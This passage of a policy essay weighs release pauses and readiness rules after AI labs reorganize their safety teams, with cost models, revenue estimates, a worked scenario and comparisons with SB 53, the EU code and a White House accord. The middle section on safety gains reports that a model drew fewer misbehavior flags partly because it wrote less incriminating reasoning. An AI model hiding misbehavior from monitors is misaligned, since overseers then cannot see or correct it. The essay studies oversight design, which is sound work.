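On the left, *d* is the added chance, because of the reorganization, that the release gate misses a serious flaw. *L* is the loss if that happens, and *r* is the share of the added risk that waiting removes. On the right, *c* is the cost of a week's delay and *T* is the number of weeks. (In the earlier notation, *r* × *d* is *p* − *q*, and *L* is *H*.)

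Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the reorganization adds 1 percentage point to the chance of missing a flaw that would cost $5 billion, and waiting removes all of that added risk. The pause then avoids an expected loss of 0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million. If each week of delay costs $20 million, the lab breaks even at 2.5 weeks. If the flaw would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion and the lab breaks even at 50 weeks.

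| Loss if the gate misses the flaw | Break-even pause if waiting removes all the added risk | If it removes half |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 2.5 weeks | 1.25 weeks |
| $100 billion | 50 weeks | 25 weeks |

Waiting might remove only half the added risk if the new team can relearn some of what its predecessors knew but not the rest.

The result is just as sensitive to *d*. If a reorganization raises a 1% risk by a quarter, as in the earlier private equity example, *d* is 0.25 percentage points and the break-even pauses shrink to about 4 days and 12.5 weeks.

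A loss of $100 billion is plausible for the most dangerous models, since OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. Premise 5 is therefore plausible for a model like GPT-6 Astra, if waiting reduces the risk. Even a one-week pause is hard to justify for a minor update to a weak model.

Some people would put *L* much higher. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock market listing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If *L* includes human extinction, almost any pause passes the test, so the formula no longer helps to decide how long a pause should be. Comparing the pause with cheaper ways of reducing the same risk would be more useful.

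### The best length for a pause

The break-even point is the longest pause that makes sense, and the best pause is shorter. The formula also doesn't show that *r* depends on *T*, because a new team needs time to learn. Suppose the team makes up half of its remaining loss every four weeks. Each extra month then removes less risk than the one before but costs the same $80 million.

| Weeks of the pause | Share of added risk removed | Saving if *L* is $100 billion | Saving if *L* is $5 billion | Cost |
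|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 50% | $500 million | $25 million | $80 million |
| 5–8 | 25% | $250 million | $12.5 million | $80 million |
| 9–12 | 12.5% | $125 million | $6.3 million | $80 million |
| 13–16 | 6.25% | $62.5 million | $3.1 million | $80 million |

With $100 billion at stake, the lab should end the pause after about 12 weeks, when it is $635 million better off than if it hadn't paused. A 50-week pause would use up the whole gain. With $5 billion at stake, the lab shouldn't pause at all, because even the first month costs more than it saves.

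A fixed 90-day pause would be about right in the first case and a waste in the second. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about slowdowns in general. Axios reports that she wants labs to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which is different from a fixed delay.

### Lost revenue

No lab has published the weekly cost of delaying a model, but OpenAI's revenue around Astra's launch allows a rough guess. In mid-August 2026, its annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a year) was just over $40 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). By early October it was $50 billion (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). If Astra, which came out in between, accounted for the entire $10 billion increase in annualized revenue, a week's delay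 would have cost about $190 million in sales.

That is probably too high. OpenAI's annualized revenue had already doubled since the end of 2025, and at that pace it would have grown by about $4 billion in those weeks anyway. That leaves $6 billion in annualized revenue, or about $115 million a week. Not all of this can be due to Astra, because OpenAI had also cut prices and put more effort into AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

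Lost sales also overstate lost profit, because serving customers costs money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). If OpenAI spent the same share of its extra sales on serving them, the lost profit would be about $50 million a week. At that rate, the break-even pauses in the first example fall from 2.5 weeks to 1 and from 50 weeks to 20.

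In September, several news outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Mills explains that this figure uses Anthropic's accounting method, which counts the full price customers pay when they buy through a cloud provider. OpenAI normally counts only its own share of some of these sales, so subtracting August's $40 billion from September's $70 billion would overestimate the increase threefold.

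A new model may also add very little revenue. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, partly because of GPT-6.2's poor reception. Delaying GPT-6.2 by a week might have cost almost nothing. But OpenAI had also dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, so the lack of a new flagship that month may have added to the slowdown.

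The cost of a delay may not rise evenly with its length. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9 and Astra eight weeks later. On September 30 it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Astra on a test of complex programming tasks at about a fifth of the cost, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's results. At that pace, a model held back for 12 weeks could be out of date before anyone buys it. The lab would then lose most of the revenue it expected from the model, not just 12 weeks of sales.

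### Competitors and the public

A lab that pauses can lose customers as well as time. Franzen notes that 80% of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and that many of them have made no long-term commitment. Those customers can quickly switch to a better model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to how impressive Astra was. But customers who switch can also come back easily, so a short pause may not do lasting damage.

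This cost is smaller for the public than for the lab. When a customer switches from OpenAI to Google, OpenAI loses a sale, but the customer still has a model to use. But much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a lab expected to bear only a fifth of a $100 billion loss, it would break even at 10 weeks instead of 50.

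A lab that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore tend to overestimate *c* and underestimate *L*, and both errors favor releasing the model. That is a reason to let someone other than the lab's executives decide how long a pause should last.

### Safety gains that users would miss

A pause also keeps people on the old model, which may be less safe than the new one. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the old model's misbehavior does $10 million of harm a week and the new one would halve it. Each week of delay then costs another $5 million, which raises *c* from $20 million to $25 million. The break-even pauses fall from 2.5 weeks to 2 and from 50 weeks to 40.

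The flags might overstate the real gain. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information in its reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the apparent improvement could be due to Astra's misbehavior being harder to spot. A simulation of ordinary coding work also provides little evidence about the rare disasters that account for most of *L*.

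Some safety improvements don't require a new model. With Astra, OpenAI began monitoring for misbehavior whenever outside customers' tasks involve tools. A lab could add such monitoring to its existing models during a pause, so users would miss only the improvements in the new model.

A pause would also keep useful tools from people defending against cyberattacks. When OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities, it acknowledged that this would block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A full pause would temporarily deprive defenders of the rest of the model. How much this matters depends on whether attackers can already get similar help elsewhere.

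### Putting off needed reforms

At $20 million a week, a 12-week pause adds $240 million to the cost of any reorganization, so managers might keep a weak safety team rather than reorganize it. Suppose the weak team misses 3% of dangerous models and a stronger one would miss 1%. If a miss would cost $100 billion, the weak team adds $2 billion in expected harm for every dangerous model it reviews, and reorganizing would be well worth $240 million. But managers would see the $240 million in the lab's accounts and would see no sign of the added risk unless something went wrong.

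Supporters of the rule can answer that managers could reorganize just after a launch, when no new model is ready. GPT-5.6 and Astra launched eight weeks apart, so a reorganization that started and finished between them would have delayed neither. Discouraging other reorganizations might even be useful. BP's Texas City refinery, for example, would probably have been safer with fewer changes of leadership.

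This answer works fairly well for planned reorganizations, but not for sudden resignations, which a lab can't schedule. The rule would also tempt managers to rush a model out just before announcing a reorganization, when the review might already be getting worse.

### Reorganizing quietly

A lab could also avoid the pause by moving people one at a time, or by denying that the changes amount to a reorganization. OpenAI disputed that it had disbanded its Preparedness team even though no release depended on whether it had. With tens of millions of dollars a week at stake, labs would have more reason to dispute what counts as a reorganization.

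Quiet reorganizations could be more dangerous than open ones. After an announcement, people at least know they need to find out who has taken over which job. If a lab avoids announcing the change, a tester with a worrying result may send it to someone who no longer handles such problems. The rule would then have caused the kind of failed handover it was meant to prevent.

Labs could reduce this problem by giving outside assessors a confidential list of who does each safety job and reporting every change to it. The assessors could then spot a series of small moves, as Britain's nuclear inspectors do. They would also need to talk to the staff, since someone can keep a title after losing the work that went with it. A check like this makes the objection manageable, but the rule is too easy to evade if the lab alone decides whether it has reorganized.

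### Threatening to resign

If the departure of a head of safety triggers a pause, that person can do the lab a lot of harm by leaving. They could threaten to leave to get more time for testing, but also to get a raise or win an argument unrelated to safety. A competitor could even try to delay the lab's next model by hiring its head of safety.

Safety staff already have some of this leverage. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused some of its work in August, according to Axios. Many people who favor a pause would welcome more influence for safety staff, especially at OpenAI, whose Safety Advisory Group has no veto. Resigning also requires staff to give up their jobs and any say over the next model.

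The lab's best defense is to make no single person indispensable, much as investment funds name several people in their key-person clauses. The threat would be much weaker if the rule exempted departures when a trained deputy was ready to take over.

### Pausing again and again

Some labs reorganize so often that one pause would run into the next. As calculated earlier, 90-day pauses after OpenAI's reorganizations would have blocked new models for about 18 of the 29 months to October 2026. At a hypothetical cost of $20 million a week, those pauses would have cost about $1.6 billion.

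The rule would presumably make labs reorganize less often, so it may delay releases less than their past reorganizations suggest. An annual limit on pauses would also reduce delays. But it would provide the least protection at the least stable labs, which would use up their allowance and then keep releasing models while they reorganized.

If a lab starts a new reorganization before its safety team has recovered from the last one, *r* stays low and the lab pays for repeated pauses that remove little risk. Delaying the next reorganization, as British nuclear regulators can at nuclear sites, would then do more good than delaying the next model.

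### Pausing alone

A lab that pauses on its own could lose ground to less careful competitors. Tech workers who petitioned for a coordinated slowdown in the summer of 2026 said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down by itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma in the title is a situation in which everyone would be better off if they all held back, but each has a reason not to.

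Anthropic takes a similar view. In June, Dawn reports, it said that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider discussion that is missing. In a passage of its scaling policy quoted by Axios, Anthropic also warns that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company will not slow down on its own.

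These arguments are mainly about stopping development, which would let other labs build better models first. A pause on releases lets research continue, so the lab keeps most of its technical lead, though it earns less and learns less from users.

OpenAI's slowdown that summer, when Anthropic saw no need for one, suggests that a lab can survive a short pause. OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures but gave no figure. Its revenue still rose by nearly 50% that quarter, compared with 45% for Anthropic. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links OpenAI's growth to demand for its newer models and business products. But OpenAI might have grown faster without the delay, and a strong new model can hide the cost of a delay, so this single case does not show that a lab can pause alone cheaply.

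Competition can also reduce the benefit of a pause. Holding back a new model prevents less harm if criminals can already get the same help from another company's model. The case for one lab pausing on its own is strongest when that lab is the first to build a model with some dangerous ability, because nobody can get that help elsewhere yet. Being ahead also makes it easier for the lab to wait without falling behind.

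An agreement between labs could spread the cost of pausing among them. In September 2026 three state lawmakers, Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California, called for a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. According to the California State Senate, the labs would negotiate the framework and third parties would verify compliance. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers describe coordinated slowdowns as "likely the only mechanisms capable" of preventing a catastrophe.

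A stability rule would fit awkwardly into such an agreement because labs reorganize at different times. Even if every lab adopted the rule, each would usually pause while the others kept releasing models. The disadvantage might even out over several years, but only if the labs reorganized about equally often.

### Reasons to prepare

The rule could also improve how labs manage their safety teams. If having a trained deputy ready would shorten a pause from 12 weeks to 2, it would save $200 million at $20 million a week. Even with only a 10% chance that the head of safety leaves in a given year, the expected saving is $20 million a year, which should be far more than training a deputy would cost. Labs would also have a reason to keep good records and fill vacancies quickly.

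But labs would gain these savings only if preparation shortened the pause. If every reorganization led to the same 90-day pause, a lab with a trained deputy would wait as long as one that had lost its whole team.

Managers might also hurry the reorganization. If the pause ended as soon as they filled every post, they could appoint people who weren't ready, or cut short the weeks when the old and new heads work together. To reward preparation rather than speed, the rule would have to keep the pause in place until the new team had shown it could do the work.

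## Release conditions short of a full pause

A lab that rejects a 12-week pause can still limit its releases by adopting a stability rule, holding all releases for a short fixed period, or adopting a readiness rule. It could also follow its usual process with no special rule.

With no special rule, the lab relies on its ordinary review. That review will still catch dangers obvious enough for a weakened team to notice, as GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability probably was, but it can easily miss a problem that only a departed tester knew about. Executives who are eager to launch benefit most from the lack of a rule, because nobody has to show that the review still works.

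A stability rule gives a weakened team time to recover without anyone having to judge how weak it is. But waiting does not replace people who have left, and the rule does not cover resignations that leave the organization chart unchanged. Managers can evade it by moving people quietly, and a head of safety can exploit it by threatening to quit.

A short automatic hold might last two weeks from the day staff learn of the reorganization, and nobody could extend it or cut it short. Two weeks is long enough to call a former team leader or find out who now receives warnings, but too short to train new evaluators. Managers could also let the hold pass without using the time.

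A readiness rule can catch a weak review whatever the cause, including a mass resignation, but not dangers that nobody knows how to test for. The lab's executives could abuse the rule by choosing an easy test or a friendly assessor, and staff who oppose a launch could do so by dragging out the test.

The choice depends heavily on how good the test is. Suppose labs plan 100 launches during reorganizations, and the reorganization has seriously weakened the release gate in 30 cases. Left alone, 5 of those 30 gates recover within two weeks and 15 within 12 weeks. A readiness test takes two weeks and wrongly fails 10% of the sound gates. A lab that fails needs 10 more weeks to fix the problem. These numbers are invented, and the delays assume that each model was ready to launch when the reorganization began.

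| Rule | Launches through a weakened gate | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 30 | None |
| Two-week hold | 25 | 200 weeks |
| 12-week stability rule | 15 | 1,200 weeks |
| Readiness rule, test catches 80% of weak gates | 6 | 510 weeks |
| Readiness rule, test catches 30% of weak gates | 21 | 360 weeks |

In this example, the readiness rule causes less delay than the stability rule whether the test is good or poor, but it is safer only if the test catches more than half of the weak gates. With a good test, it lets through fewer than half as many risky launches as the stability rule and causes less than half the delay.

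### What a readiness rule would require

A workable readiness rule could have five conditions: named people for each sign-off, a handover record, a trial review, proof that reviewers can delay a launch, and outside confirmation. The lab would check all five before every major release. The trial review is the most expensive, so its result could stay valid for a year unless the lab changes its safety teams or their reporting lines, or loses a quarter of its evaluators within three months.

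The lab names one person to give each sign-off a release needs, and a deputy for that person. Both accept in writing, and the deputy must already have worked on at least one full review. Nobody may sign off on the review of evidence they produced. The condition fails if any of these roles is still listed as "to be appointed."

The handover record lists every open finding about the model and every safeguard the lab has promised. For each finding, it gives the reasons to distrust the result, the remaining work and the person who will do it. For each safeguard, it gives an owner, a due date and evidence of whether the safeguard works yet. If a test has no open questions, the outgoing tester has to write that down, because a blank entry could also mean that nobody looked. The incoming tester repeats the main points back, a step borrowed from the hospital program that reduced medical errors, and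 both testers sign the record. If the outgoing tester has already left and won't answer questions, the new team repeats the tests that matter most to the release decision.

In the trial, the new team reviews an earlier model without seeing the old team's report. Someone outside the team then compares the two sets of findings. The model should be one whose results the lab never published, such as an intermediate version from training, so that the new team can't look up the answers. The team passes if it misses at most one of the old team's serious findings, provided the missed finding had not affected the release decision.

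The trial needs enough findings to tell a good team from a weak one. Suppose a good team has a 95% chance of making each finding and a weak team has a 60% chance. If the old team made eight serious findings, the good team passes 94% of the time and the weak team 11%. With only three findings, the weak team would pass 65% of the time. These figures assume that the findings are independent. A team that has lost its only expert on some subject will probably miss several findings at once, so a real trial would be less reliable.

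The new team may also find a flaw its predecessors missed. That would count in the team's favor, and the lab should then check whether any model already released has the same flaw.

Reviewers also need the power to delay a launch, and an organization chart is poor evidence that they have it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Executives had asked for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. This happened before the July reorganization, so a lab should check its reviewers' authority even when it isn't reorganizing.

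To pass this check, the lab would let a named reviewer hold any launch for, say, seven days. The chief executive could overrule the reviewer only in writing, with a copy to the board. An outside assessor would then ask a junior tester to report a serious but fictional finding. The lab passes if the report reaches the reviewer within a day and launch preparations stop. Surprise drills annoy people and waste some of their time, so a lab would not want to run them often.

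Finally, someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch confirms that the lab has met the other four conditions. The board's safety committee could do this, using evidence from outside assessors who have watched the trial. The committee would confirm only that the review works, not that the model is safe. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, third-party audits before deployment were among the highest-ranked measures, with 62% to 87% agreement depending on the type of risk. The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show how many dangerous models such audits would stop.

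### Different conditions for different releases

Applying all five conditions to every release would be wasteful, and for urgent fixes it would be dangerous.

| Release | Sign-offs | Handover record | Trial | Power to delay | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security fix | One named person | Updated afterward | No | No | No |
| Small update | All that apply | Items the update affects | No | Last check still valid | No |
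| Model at a new capability threshold | All | Complete | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights | All | Complete | Yes, including attempts to remove safeguards | Yes | Yes, from two assessors |

A security fix should go out immediately, and a second person can review it within a few days. This exemption should cover only changes that don't affect the model's abilities. Otherwise a lab could call a more capable model a fix because it refuses more harmful requests.

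Ten updates that each make a model slightly better at hacking may look unimportant individually, but the tenth version could be far more dangerous than the original. The lab should therefore compare each update with the last version that went through a full review, not with the previous update. The European code of practice already requires something similar. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available online from the Future of Life Institute, a company that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier safety case must finish a new assessment before it releases the change.

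A model that crosses a new capability threshold needs all five conditions because the lab has never had to judge such a model. The new team cannot rely on its predecessors' conclusions about weaker models.

Open weights are the files that make up a trained model, published for anyone to download. A lab that finds a flaw in a model running on its own computers can add a filter or withdraw the model. It cannot recall downloaded copies, and users can often remove the safeguards through further training. Suppose a missed flaw does $100 million of harm a month. If the lab fixes it after two months, the total is $200 million. If the weights are public and the harm continues for three years, the total is $3.6 billion.

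That calculation overstates the danger of a model no more capable than those people can already download, since withholding it would prevent little harm. If the model would be the most capable one available for download, the lab could first offer it only through its own servers, then publish the weights some months later, after seeing how people try to misuse it.

### A team split five weeks before launch

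Suppose a lab has one team of 12 evaluators. Five weeks before the planned launch of a new model, it splits the team into a biology team and a cybersecurity team, and one evaluator moves to another department. The head of the old team stays for two more weeks. The model will run only on the lab's own servers, and it is the lab's first to cross a new cybersecurity threshold, so all five conditions apply.

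In the first week, the lab finds that one of its six sign-offs has no deputy. It appoints someone who worked on the previous review, which takes two days. The old head and the two new ones write the handover record, which lists 14 open findings and 9 promised safeguards, including an account-monitoring system that the new head of cybersecurity had never heard of. The system is not finished, so they assign it an owner and a due date before the launch.

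The trial takes up the second and third weeks. An outside assessor picks an earlier model on which the old team had made eight serious findings, and the new teams reproduce six. The two they miss came from tests in which the model works alone on a hacking task for several days. Only the evaluator who moved to another department knew how to set up these tests properly, and neither new team noticed that its own version was too easy.

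During the trial, the assessor also stages a warning. It reaches the named reviewer in three hours, and the reviewer stops launch preparations until the assessor explains.

| Condition | Result by the end of week 3 |
|---|---|
| Named people for each sign-off | Failed at first, fixed in two days |
| Handover record | Passed, with one safeguard to finish |
| Trial review | Failed, with two of eight findings missed |
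| Power to delay the launch | Passed |
| Outside confirmation | Withheld until the new teams pass a trial |

The board's safety committee postpones the launch by two weeks. It considered launching on time with the model's ability to work alone switched off, but the lab would need about as long to test whether users could switch it back on. Meanwhile, the lab can keep releasing security fixes and small updates to its existing models.

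In week 4, the evaluator returns temporarily, teaches two colleagues to run the long tests and repeats them on the new model. The teams spend the next two weeks on a second trial with a different model, because they now know the answers for the first. They reproduce eight of the nine serious findings, and the one they miss had not affected the original release decision. In week 7, the assessor confirms the result. The monitoring system is working by then, and the lab launches the new model at the end of the week.

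At $20 million a week, the delay costs $40 million. A 12-week stability rule would have delayed the launch by seven weeks, at a cost of $140 million, and might have left the long tests unchanged. A two-week hold would have ended three weeks before the launch date and changed nothing. With no special rule, the lab would have launched on time without knowing that some of its tests were too easy.

If the repeated tests find nothing new about the model, the lab will have spent $40 million to confirm its original conclusion. Most delays under a readiness rule would probably end this way, so the rule is worth having only if the rare delays that do find something new prevent very serious harm, as they could for a model at a new threshold.

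### What California's law could support

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold doesn't measure a model's abilities, so a lab could train a dangerous model efficiently enough to stay below it. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires a state agency to recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition.

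The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and what internal governance ensures that it does so. With each new frontier model, the company must also report how far it involved outside evaluators. These duties fit well with the sign-off list and the outside confirmation, but the law doesn't specify who must review a model or what happens when the reviewers leave.

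The law also does not require notice of a safety reorganization. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, but the law does not define the term, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. If the framework assigns a decision to a team that no longer exists, the company arguably has to publish a change, though perhaps only after the next launch. If the framework assigns the decision to "senior leadership," the company could replace every senior leader without revising the framework.

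SB 53 could do more if a lab wrote the readiness conditions into its own framework, because California's attorney general could then seek a penalty if the lab released a model without meeting them. The conditions would fit easily into METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws on both SB 53 and the European code and already has sections on who is responsible for risks and what resources they get. But the same penalty gives labs a reason to keep their promises vague. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the maximum is $1 million per violation, only a twentieth of the cost of one week's delay in the example above.

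### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to requiring notice. Companies that sign it must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility for serious risks, and must keep this description up to date. For each update, they must log what changed and why, then give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days of approving it.

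The AI Office should therefore eventually learn of a reorganization that moved responsibility from one post to another. But the five days run from the approval of the new text, not from the reorganization, so the company could release a model in between. The description also only has to be high-level, so a company that lost half its evaluators, or put a new person in every existing post, might have nothing to update.

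OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which referred to the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness by title, shows how this could work. After both people left, OpenAI did not need to change the framework if it replaced them, but if it abolished their posts, it should have updated the framework and sent the new version to the AI Office.

The code could also help with the trial and the handover record. For each important test, a company must give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model was asked and how it responded. In the earlier biology example, 60 of the 200 answers were refusals, which the scoring program counted as wrong. Five random examples from that test would include at least one refusal about 84% of the time. Someone at the AI Office would still have to read the examples and realize that refusals had lowered the score. The company also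 may not have to send them until the day of the release.

Companies that don't sign the code can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to demand information, examine models and order recalls were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could then ask a lab about a reorganization, even though the code doesn't require the lab to announce it.

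### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, overlaps most with the readiness conditions. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for controls on models during training and deployment, both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator to check that the controls work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The outside auditor could run the trial, and the board committee could decide whether a launch goes ahead.

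Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and they aim to have the board committee meet. As of early December, the auditors had no deadline for finishing any work. The commitments remain voluntary, and Trump has called them "morally binding."

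Neither the Accord's four layers nor the new deadlines include notice of a safety reorganization, and the December deadline could cause several reorganizations. A company that creates a new team to monitor model safety, rather than using an existing one, will probably take people and duties from its current safety teams. Under a strict stability rule, it would have to stop releasing models while it complied with the Accord, whereas a readiness rule would let it continue if it showed that the review still worked.

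None of the three requires a lab to tell anyone when it reorganizes its safety teams. A notice requirement would be a modest addition to any of them. A lab could have 10 days to report changes in who signs off on its releases, as US airlines do when a required manager leaves. The notice could be confidential, since it would be meant to prompt questions about the next release.

### Whether labs would reduce it to paperwork

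The most serious objection to a readiness rule is that a lab under pressure to launch will learn to pass the rule's test without being ready. It could appoint deputies who never do the work, sign handover records that omit awkward findings and hire an assessor who asks few questions. Managers at British Energy sometimes signed the forms for staff cuts after the staff had left. A false certificate of readiness could be worse than none, because executives might release a model they would otherwise have held back.

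Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the Accord, warns that careless auditors can undercut those who do the work properly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Both commentaries come from people at firms that sell audits and could gain business from strict rules for auditors. Their concern is still reasonable, because a lab that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The European code defines an independent outsider as one with no financial dependence on the company, so a small firm that earned most of its income from one lab would not qualify.

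The trial is the best protection against empty paperwork, because a manager can sign a form without doing the work, but a team can't reach the right findings without knowing how to run the test. Someone could still cheat by leaking the old report or choosing an easy model. This is harder if an outsider picks the model at the last minute, keeps the old findings and sometimes plants an error, such as scoring refusals as wrong answers.

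A tester who knows that the trial was rigged can also report it. SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. From 2027 the attorney general will publish anonymized yearly reports based on whistleblowers' disclosures, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). But the October dismissals at OpenAI may make staff at any lab hesitate to speak up.

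These safeguards make cheating harder but don't rule it out. A stability rule has the advantage that outsiders can check a date more easily than the quality of a test. A lab could combine the two rules by pausing releases for 12 weeks by default after a reorganization, and ending the pause early if its safety organization passes an independent assessor's trial. If no credible assessor were available, or the lab refused to let one in, the lab would have to wait the full 12 weeks. The pause might not repair the review, but it would at least give the lab a strong financial reason to agree to a real test.
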